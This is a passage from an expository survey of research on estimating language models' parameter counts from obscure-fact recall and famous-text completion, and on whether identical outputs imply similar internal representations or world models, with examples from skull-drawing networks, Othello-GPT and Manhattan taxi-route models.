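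A partial outside check comes from xAI, whose chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li's first version estimated 2.1 and 3.2 trillion, which is closer than its interval would suggest. But the re-analysis's corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5, which had scored slightly higher than Grok-4, from 4.1 to 1.3 trillion. They would probably also have put Grok-4 well below its announced size, though with that size still inside the wider interval. Two related models are too few to show which scoring rule is better.

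### Facts and reasoning at a fixed size

One of Li's findings held up in every test in the re-analysis. Among open models of the same size, newer ones were no better than older ones at recalling obscure facts, although they did much better on reasoning tests.

Li had set out to test a claim about how quickly models improve for their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's *capability density* as

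ρ = N_effective / N_actual

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score. If a model with 2 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 6 / 2 = 3. The researchers trained small reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts their loss on test answers from model size and the amount of training data. They also used existing open models to fit a second formula, which predicts the test score from the loss. Working backwards from a score to a loss, and from that loss to a model size, gives the effective size.

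Across 29 open models, the highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for example, came out about four months after Mistral-7B and matched or beat it with 35% as many parameters. At this rate, a developer could match a 70-billion-parameter model a year later with fewer than 6 billion parameters.

Density can rise without any change in how efficiently weights store information. Xiao and colleagues define effective size using a reference model trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer can raise density by training a model of the same size on far more text. Most effective sizes are also far larger than the largest reference model, and the researchers note that the growth rate depends on which tests they use. Four of their five tests measure reasoning, mathematics or programming, and the fifth, MMLU, mixes knowledge with reasoning.

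Li added release dates to the analysis of obscure facts, using 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

If the number of parameters needed for a given score had halved every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.2 percentage points a month. The measured change was −0.1 points a month (95% interval −0.3 to +0.1). The re-analysis repeated the test with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning versions of models, without the open landmark models, and with and without the floor. The change never exceeded 0.4 points a month in either direction.

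Li also compared scores that developers had published for other tests. In the first version of the paper, the monthly changes at a fixed size were:

| Test | Open models | Change per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 89 | −0.06 |

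Scores rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. A high GPQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model is large, because a much smaller model may reach the same score a year later. Factual recall is a more stable indicator of size. The SimpleQA result supports this, but it comes from only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

Li explains the difference by saying that training can compress skills but not unrelated facts. The capacity experiments with invented biographies support this in principle. However, a flat trend would also appear if open models had spare capacity but their developers kept training them on similar text, repeated about as often. The trend has exceptions, such as the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which slightly outscored the older and larger V3.2 on factual questions. The trend is an average over models released from 2023 to 2026,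 and may not hold if developers begin to favour rare facts in training or leave them out.

### Completing famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) replaces obscure facts with texts that almost every developer is likely to have used in training. The method prompts a model for the next word in short fragments of 37 well-known works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Each answer can be checked against the original text, so no judge is needed.

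The method rests on two assumptions:

1. A sufficiently popular text makes up about the same share of every model's training data.
2. Among the remaining influences on accuracy, the number of parameters matters most.

For each text, Nikolić chose 100 random positions at each of six fragment lengths, from 4 to 24 words, tried five wordings of the request, and counted a position as correct if any of them produced the right word. Four recent, little-known texts served as a baseline for how well a model predicts prose it has probably not memorised. Each model had two scores for every combination of text and length, its measured accuracy and that accuracy minus the baseline, for a total of 444.

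Principal component analysis then reduced these numbers to a single score, z, by finding the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them *dense* (every parameter takes part in every prediction), the best fit was

N = 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

with N in billions. The R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and repeated the procedure, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

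For other models, the method reports only a lower bound, which is the larger of two figures. One is half the size given by the formula. For the other, the method treats the model as larger than any of the 19 dense models that it beats in accuracy across the texts by a margin that chance would rarely produce, and takes the size of the largest of these.

The lower bounds were correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but some were very loose. They ranged from 86% of the true size for WizardLM-2-8x22B to 11% for MiMo-V2-Pro, a trillion-parameter model with a bound of 111 billion. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model cannot recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the formula should never overestimate its size. However, the formula overestimated WizardLM at 302 billion parameters instead of 176 billion, and the bound was valid only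 because the method halves the estimate.

Among 21 closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o all had a bound of 111 billion, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have held its models to a strict size limit. The identical bounds are weak evidence for that, because all three came from the pairwise comparison, which can only return the size of one of the 19 dense models. Two closed models of quite different sizes will share a bound if both beat the 111-billion model and neither clearly beats the next larger one, which has 124 billion. For the same reason, the comparison cannot give a bound above 405 billion.

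To test the first assumption, Nikolić ranked the 37 texts by how accurately each model completed them. The rankings of any two models agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order. For the four obscure texts, the average was only 0.43, but four texts are too few for a reliable comparison, since swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. These results fit the idea that models have seen the famous texts in similar proportions. But if one developer had repeated all 37 texts twice as often as another, its model could look larger without any change in the ranking. The second assumption has no separate test. The close fit supports it for the 19 dense models, but a closed model could have been trained differently.

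### What else changes the score

A model's training data can affect its factual recall more than its size does. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on anonymised text with ordinary models of the same design and size. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% and its anonymised counterpart scored 3.9%. An ordinary model with only 135 million parameters scored 12.5%, which is still higher than the anonymised model. A low score is therefore evidence of a small model only if we know that the training text contained the facts.

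Ordinary training text also covers some facts far better than others. For 78 of Li's Wikidata questions, the number of visits to the subject's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. For the most prominent subjects, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, presumably because a famous bridge appears in thousands of documents but few mention when it opened. The models had learned a lot about computer scientists associated with widely used software, even those whom other researchers seldom cited.

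The choice of subjects can favour one developer over another. Of the 600 questions in the three hardest tiers, 259 are about computer scientists, so a model trained on more text about computing would look larger than an equally large model trained on more text about history.

Refusals can produce even bigger errors. In the revised paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the revised line, which has a slope of 0.159, that gap would make the older model about 22 times as large. But Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions and the older model declined 15%, so much of the gap may reflect a policy on when to answer. There is no way to tell from the scores how many of the declined questions Sonnet 4 would have answered correctly.

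The famous-text method partly avoids this problem because it instructs models to give their best guess at the next word. The two methods even show opposite trends for Anthropic's small Haiku models. The estimate in Li's first version fell from 158 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 65 billion for Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bound rose from 35 to 49 billion.

A model's estimated size can change when it reasons before answering, even though its weights stay the same. Across 27 pairs in Li's first version, reasoning mode raised scores by 2.2 points on average, enough to increase the estimated size 1.4-fold. For Grok-4.20, the estimate rose from 110 to 540 billion parameters. Removing the floor reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.2-fold to 1.2-fold, but Grok-4.20's was still 3.9-fold. Nikolić excludes models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, which leaves out several of the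 best-known ones.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, could make the estimate too high or too low. A distilled model trained mostly on worked solutions may reason well but recall few facts, which would make it look smaller than it is. One trained on text packed with rare facts might look larger, although it could not store more than its capacity allows. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models usually had lower density than the originals, but they mainly measured reasoning and programming. Readers of the re-analysis suggested running Li's test on open models known to be distilled, which would test the effect directly.

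If a model can use a search tool, its answers give no bound on its size, because it can answer without having stored the fact. Li doubts that the tested services were secretly looking up answers, because no model got more than about 28% of tier 7 right, and a good search engine should have found many more.

Size estimates for the largest closed models are also extrapolations. The data behind Li's revised line include only a few open models with a trillion parameters or more, the largest being DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 assumes that the line stays straight up to about three times that size. The line cannot stay straight forever, because it reaches a score of 100% at about 58 trillion parameters. If it levels off sooner, the method will underestimate the size of models beyond the point where it does.

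### Minimum size and total knowledge

The inequality at the start of this section gives a true minimum, whereas Li's line gives the typical size of a model with a certain score. A model can be much smaller than that. In the first version, the line put Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion, which would be seven times too high as a minimum. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds, but this corrects for only one source of error. Nikolić's bounds are safer because they include a margin, but the evidence for them is also empirical, because it consists of their having held for the 16 models on which anyone could check them.

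For this reason Li calls the result "effective knowledge capacity", meaning the size of an ordinary open model that would recall as much. Read this way, the score is useful for ranking models by their knowledge of rare facts, even where its estimates of their parameter counts are wrong. In the revised paper, the total size of a mixture-of-experts model predicts its score better than the number of parameters active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This is consistent with the finding that idle experts still store facts. Part of the difference arises because the active counts vary so little. According to the re-analysis, using active counts instead of totals in the first version made the typical error in predicted size only about 13% larger.

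Neither kind of estimate shows how much a model knows in total. The questions leave out skills, grammar and anything a model could deduce, and facts that a model fails to state may still be in its weights. Estimating knowledge from size would also require assuming how full the weights are. At 2 bits per parameter, the re-analysed and revised estimates for GPT-5.5 would give it room for 3 to 9 trillion bits. But in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, two versions of a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters had the same capacity, and the one trained on anonymised text answered less than a tenth as many of the factual questions as the other.

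## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

Obscure facts are good evidence of stored knowledge because no rule produces them. Much impressive output is weaker evidence because simple rules can produce it. For example, a short program can draw a simulated valley with rocks, streams and ten thousand trees, though the scene seems to need a great deal of stored detail. The argument from outputs depends on the assumption that better output needs more stored structure, and people often assume that the structure must be better organised too. We can test both assumptions on simple programs and very small networks, because we can examine everything they produce.

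### Long outputs from short programs

Suppose a one-megabyte program generates terrain. It takes a 64-bit number, called a seed, and always draws the same landscape from the same seed. The program and the seed together describe the landscape completely, which limits its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(landscape) ≤ length of program + length of seed + c

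Here c is a small constant for the instructions that combine the two. One megabyte is 8 million bits, so about 8 million bits are enough to specify any of the landscapes. If each one consists of a billion 16-bit heights, its file is 2,000 times longer. There are 2⁶⁴ seeds, or about 18 billion billion, so anyone who already has the generator can specify any of the landscapes with 64 bits.

The amount of detail in a generated terrain is weak evidence of how much information the generator stores. If the generator can compute the height at any point, drawing the terrain at twice the resolution quadruples the size of the output file but leaves the program nearly unchanged.

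This bound limits how much a network needs to store to draw a landscape, but a network that draws one may store far more. A program that has to run quickly may also need more stored structure than the shortest program does, and epiplexity takes this into account. The bound does not weaken the evidence from the phone table, because a correct number has to match a particular person's, while an invented valley does not have to match anything.

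### Two drawings of a skull

Two networks can also produce the same output in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Both are compositional pattern-producing networks, which compute the colour of one pixel at a time. Each network takes the pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs its hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position on a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture, and a finer grid produces a sharper picture from the same weights.

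The picture shows the network's output for every position on the grid. Researchers can draw each hidden neuron the same way, colouring every position by the neuron's activation there. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

Some neurons apply functions that create regular patterns. A sine produces repeating stripes, and a bell-shaped function produces symmetry. For example, if x is the horizontal position, a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the value 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later neurons receive x only through this neuron, whatever they draw on the left also appears on the right. The network can then produce both eye sockets from one specification.

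The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by changing the networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever they found interesting. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any picture looked like a skull.

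Kumar and colleagues made the second skull by training a network with gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in the first. All three attempts to train a network with the evolved network's irregular wiring failed. The researchers therefore rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then trained the layered design from new random weights for 100,000 steps.

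The two skulls look identical, but the neuron pictures differ. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and many of its neurons just pass an existing pattern to the next layer. The trained network contains many more distinct patterns, including irregular patches and fine stripes that hardly resemble a skull. Its pictures become symmetrical only at the final output, after 12 layers.

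Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened, and changing another closed one eye, while most of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. The paper shows selected examples, but the researchers published the full set.

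They call a representation *fractured* if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as the trained network does when it builds the two sides of the skull separately. They call it *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. In a trained network that drew an apple, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. In the evolved version, one weight swung the stem without changing anything else.

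The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training a network for a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of disorder, possibly even in large language models. Kumar and colleagues contrast it with a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism that it doesn't share with other concepts. Even if the hypothesis doesn't hold in general, the skull example shows that a network can produce good output without well-organised structure.

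### From one picture to a language model

Pictures of single neurons would hide any orderly features that the trained network spreads over many neurons, so the disorder could be an illusion. Kumar and colleagues checked this by redrawing the hidden states along their main directions of variation, and found only slightly more order. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and the trained network's picture still broke up while the evolved network's picture changed in meaningful ways. Networks with a more standard kind of neuron showed similar disorder. The researchers judged all these pictures by eye and gave no numerical score for fracture.

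Unlike the other network, the evolved one grew gradually, from ancestors that people selected, and had no set target. Any of these differences could explain its orderly structure. A study by Woolley and Stanley (2011), which Kumar and colleagues cite, used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce Picbreeder images, without human selection. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent, although network size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

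A more serious limitation is that each network draws only one picture. The training objective measured the error in each pixel and did not reward using the same mechanism for both sides of the face. A language model is trained on many texts that involve the same rule of arithmetic, so one shared mechanism would improve many more predictions. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it develops a shared representation of symmetry. They have not run this experiment, and they accept that more examples could either unify the network's representation or fracture it further.

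Their tests of large models are informal. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed all three times to do the same with words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

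Each of these tests used about three attempts, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and the failures have other possible explanations. In the word test, the sentence began "I am coming", and GPT-4o changed "am" as well as the first word, possibly because replacing only "I" with "You" would have made the sentence ungrammatical. Such tests also cannot settle the matter because a network can give perfect output from fractured internals, as the skull example shows. A model that stops making a mistake may have unified its mechanisms or learned another special case.

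Studies of models' internals provide more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite research that found language models doing arithmetic with many partial rules, such as one that applies only to numbers in a certain range. When Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rough estimate of the total. In both cases, several mechanisms serve one skill, but these examples do not show how much of a large model works this way.

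Duplicated mechanisms can matter even if no ordinary input reveals them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree after an intervention in the process that produced the data. In the skull example, the intervention was a change to the weights.

### Changing the hidden states and keeping the output

Mathematics can show exactly how much freedom a network has to change its hidden states without changing its output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps:

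h = W₁x

ŷ = W₂h = W₂W₁x

The first weight matrix, W₁, turns the input x into a hidden state h, and the second, W₂, turns h into the output ŷ. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel. The output stays the same for every input, but each hidden state h becomes Qh.

Suppose the hidden states vary equally and independently in two directions, which gives an effective rank of 2. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, that direction accounts for 99% of the variance and the effective rank falls to about 1.06, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that linked items to their positions in a hierarchy, finding weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden states formed the shape of an elephant.

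They obtained a similar result with a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted the weights so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, while its predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Other changes preserve the output exactly. One is to add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which may add a new direction to the hidden states. Another is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

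If a network's hidden states and output weights are as small as possible overall, the training data alone determine how similar the hidden states for any two inputs are. In the hierarchy task, networks that met this constraint had more similar hidden states for items that were closer in the hierarchy. Networks that don't meet it can also carry irrelevant parts of the input into their hidden states. The states then occupy more directions, but this doesn't help with the task.

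Braun and colleagues asked what could favour the orderly solutions. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does resistance to noise in the input, because both depend only on what the whole network computes. Noise in the weights does favour them. With suitably scaled noise, the average loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

which adds the squares of all the hidden activations and all the output weights. (X contains all the training inputs.) Take a network with one weight per layer that multiplies its input by 6, and give it the input 1. Weights of 1 and 6 give a sum of 37, and weights of 2 and 3 give 13. Two equal weights of about 2.45 give 12, the lowest possible, so they tolerate noise best.

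This may help explain why the skull networks differ. Picbreeder changed networks at random in every generation, so a lineage could continue only if its pictures stayed interesting after those changes. Gradient descent on a single picture had no such requirement. But the theory covers only simple linear networks and does not predict which solution a given training method will find. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour small weights, which would make orderly solutions more common than the theory requires.

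### How far the output determines the final layer

Language models have less freedom at their last layer. In a standard model, the probability of token y after text x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is a fixed list of numbers for each token, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Suppose two models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their states and token lists spread over all the available dimensions. An *identifiability* theorem then says that

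f(x) = A f*(x)

where f and f* are the final states of the two models and A is an invertible table. Their final states must therefore be linear transformations of each other. Such a transformation can still stretch some directions and shrink others, so even identical outputs do not fix the effective rank.

In practice, two models' probabilities are never exactly the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the theorem's conclusion can fail completely when the outputs are very close but not identical. For example, the final states of two image classifiers might form one cluster per label, with the clusters arranged around a circle in a different order in each model. Both models place a picture of a truck nearest to the "truck" direction. If the numbers in the lists g(y) are large enough, both give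 "truck" a probability of 99.99%. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the other labels, which hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

In a simulation of this effect, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the lists from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the two models' states never rose above 0.001. (It would be 1 if the states were linear transformations of each other.)

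The researchers saw a similar rearrangement in two real image classifiers whose final states had only two dimensions. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation between their states was 0.55. The classifiers thus performed almost equally well with different states, but their outputs were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1 between their predictions.

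Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between models, which compares the logarithms of their probabilities and so takes unlikely labels into account. If this distance is ε and the final states have M dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. This bound is useful only if 2Mε is below 1. For a model of width 4,096, ε would have to be below about 0.00012. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to apply.

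In simple classification experiments, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar outputs and more similar final states. Larger networks may therefore end up alike in practice even where the theory doesn't guarantee it. The theorems cover only the final layer, and researchers do not yet have comparable results for earlier layers.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The strongest case for such convergence is the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images, text and brain activity as projections of the same world, and proposes to test whether better models also resemble the brain more closely.

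Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar states in the vision model, and the ten captions whose states in the language model were most similar to that of the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, and got a score of 0.135. On average, about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance.

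With so few pictures, two models may share a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions, and the score fell to 0.008. With that many to search, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35–62% of their neighbours. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so the two kinds of model represent broad categories similarly but not fine distinctions.

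Huh and colleagues also found that stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend levelled off for recent models when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found, according to Koepke and colleagues, that the size of a network affects some common similarity measures. Once they corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but the agreement between near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods covered about 1% of a small collection, so this agreement is also about broad categories. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal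 Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of pictures can also raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

Models of the same kind agree much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of pictures and compared how the models arranged pictures within a category, such as one breed of dog. Correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. The arrangement of a language model's states is therefore far from arbitrary, which is evidence against drawing broad conclusions from the elephants and the skull. The agreement could come from similar training text as easily as from a shared model of reality.

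But these scores compare only how hidden states are arranged. Two models can place 95 near the same numbers whether they add with one general mechanism or five special cases. They can also both place Lyon near Marseille even if only one stores the year Lyon's university opened. Convergence therefore doesn't rule out fracture or measure how much knowledge a model stores.

### Copies that add no knowledge

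Fractured copies can raise a network's measured complexity without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a network stores the phone table twice and uses one copy for questions in English and the other for questions in French. It still stores only 33 million bits of knowledge about the table, because the second copy adds no new numbers. But its hidden states may use different directions for the two languages. If the two sets of directions are perpendicular and have equal variance, the effective rank of all the states together is about twice that of the states for either language. A sparse autoencoder could also learn separate features for the two copies, which would inflate the feature count.

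The trained skull network and the evolved network draw the same picture, but the trained one has many more distinct neuron patterns. This is a real example, though a very small one, of networks with the same outputs and different internals.

Copies also take up room. At 2 bits per parameter, one phone table needs about 17 million parameters and two copies need about 33 million. In a network that is already full, a second copy would displace other facts, so the network could become more complex internally while it stored less knowledge. The duplication might also go unnoticed until somebody corrected a phone number in the English copy and the network still gave the old number in French.

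## Whether good predictions show a stored model of the world

A system that simulates an environment has to predict what happens next in it, such as the next move in a game or the next frame of a video. Accurate predictions can come from several sources, though according to the argument from outputs, a system that makes them must hold a model of how the environment works.

A network that predicts a taxi's next turn in Manhattan might track the *state*, which is the taxi's current intersection. It might also hold the *rules of change*, in this case a street map, which determines where each turn leads. Or it might use *shortcuts*, local patterns such as "after three blocks north, a fourth is usually possible", which often work without a map or a location. Because the state differs from ride to ride, the network has to compute it in its hidden states. The weights hold the rules and shortcuts,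 which are the same for every ride.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a shortcut. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. Any column that still has room is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

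### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares, but a list of moves gives only the square played.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only the list of moves and was told nothing about the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

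They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

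Part of the board is easy to predict from the moves alone, because a disc often keeps the colour it started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a baseline that includes who played on each square and when, but does not compute which discs were flipped. The claim that the network tracks the board was best supported when the probes used player-relative labels.

Probes cannot show whether the network uses the board to choose its moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the hidden states until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses the board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions, the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered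 boards could never occur in a legal game, so the network could not have seen them in training, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is strong evidence that the network computes a board and uses it. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that conclusion but argues that calling the board a "world model" does not justify claiming that the network understands its world. The board also does not represent much stored knowledge. It takes at most 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101, bits to describe, and all of that information follows from the moves and the rules. The weights hold a way of computing the board.

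### One rule or a thousand patterns

The network might compute legal moves with one general rule or with a long list of special cases, such as "C4 is legal if D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one of mine". Across all directions and distances, there are 960 such patterns for the 60 squares on which players can move. A network that recognised all 960 would identify every legal move without a general rule. At about 10 bits per pattern, the list would take less than 10,000 bits. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, enough for about 50 million bits at 2 bits each, so it had enough space to store the list without needing a more compact method.

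In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found many special cases of this kind. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a flowchart that reaches a prediction after at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of 2,048 neurons well (an R² above 0.7). They also describe a neuron that other researchers had found, which responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The condition is specific to these squares, so it does not cover the same event one row down.

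To check that the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off those associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. They compared positions where that pattern applied with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second.

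The neurons therefore perform the function their decision trees describe. But in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways to recognise legal moves. Singh and colleagues also cite circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit local rules. Othello-GPT appears to combine an accurate representation of the board with many special cases and some more general mechanisms.

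### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues designed tests that need only a model's outputs. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, and took pick-up and drop-off points from public taxi records. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

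All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of points 96–99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe recovered the taxi's location from the hidden states at least 91% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks treated equivalent states as the same. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. For each such pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network predicted were possible after the first route. The network failed if it gave any turn in these continuations a probability of 1% or less after the second route. The researchers call the share of pairs that the network passed *compression*.

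The test for keeping different states apart uses continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. It yields two scores:

recall = true differences that the network reproduces / all true differences

precision = the network's differences that are real / all the network's differences

Finally, the researchers forced detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. The last three columns show the share of rides the network completed legally.

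| Training routes | Compression | Precision | Recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route examples average about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. About the same share of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

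The random-walk network did much better, probably in part because its training data included taxis in odd places heading in odd directions. But it also had 39 times as much training text and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network, so the type of route may not fully explain the difference. Its compression score also needs careful interpretation because the test is strict. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all sets of 30 would contain at least one failure.

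Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when real ones could not explain a route. The resulting map still had many impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random errors by a system with the right map.

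The same tests gave a very different result for the Othello-GPT trained on random games. It scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for precision and recall, and it completed at least 96% of games legally at every rate of forced moves. A version trained on championship games also completed every game legally when no moves were forced, but it scored 0.00 for compression and completed only 5% of games legally when a tenth of its moves were replaced at random.

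### A wrong map or a lost position

A network with a perfect map can still make wrong moves if it loses track of its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that this explains part of the poor scores, because detours and unusual continuations take the network into situations unlike those in its training data, where it loses track. When the researchers moved the destination further away, the network made more illegal moves and its compression score fell, with a correlation of −0.957 across seven distance bands.

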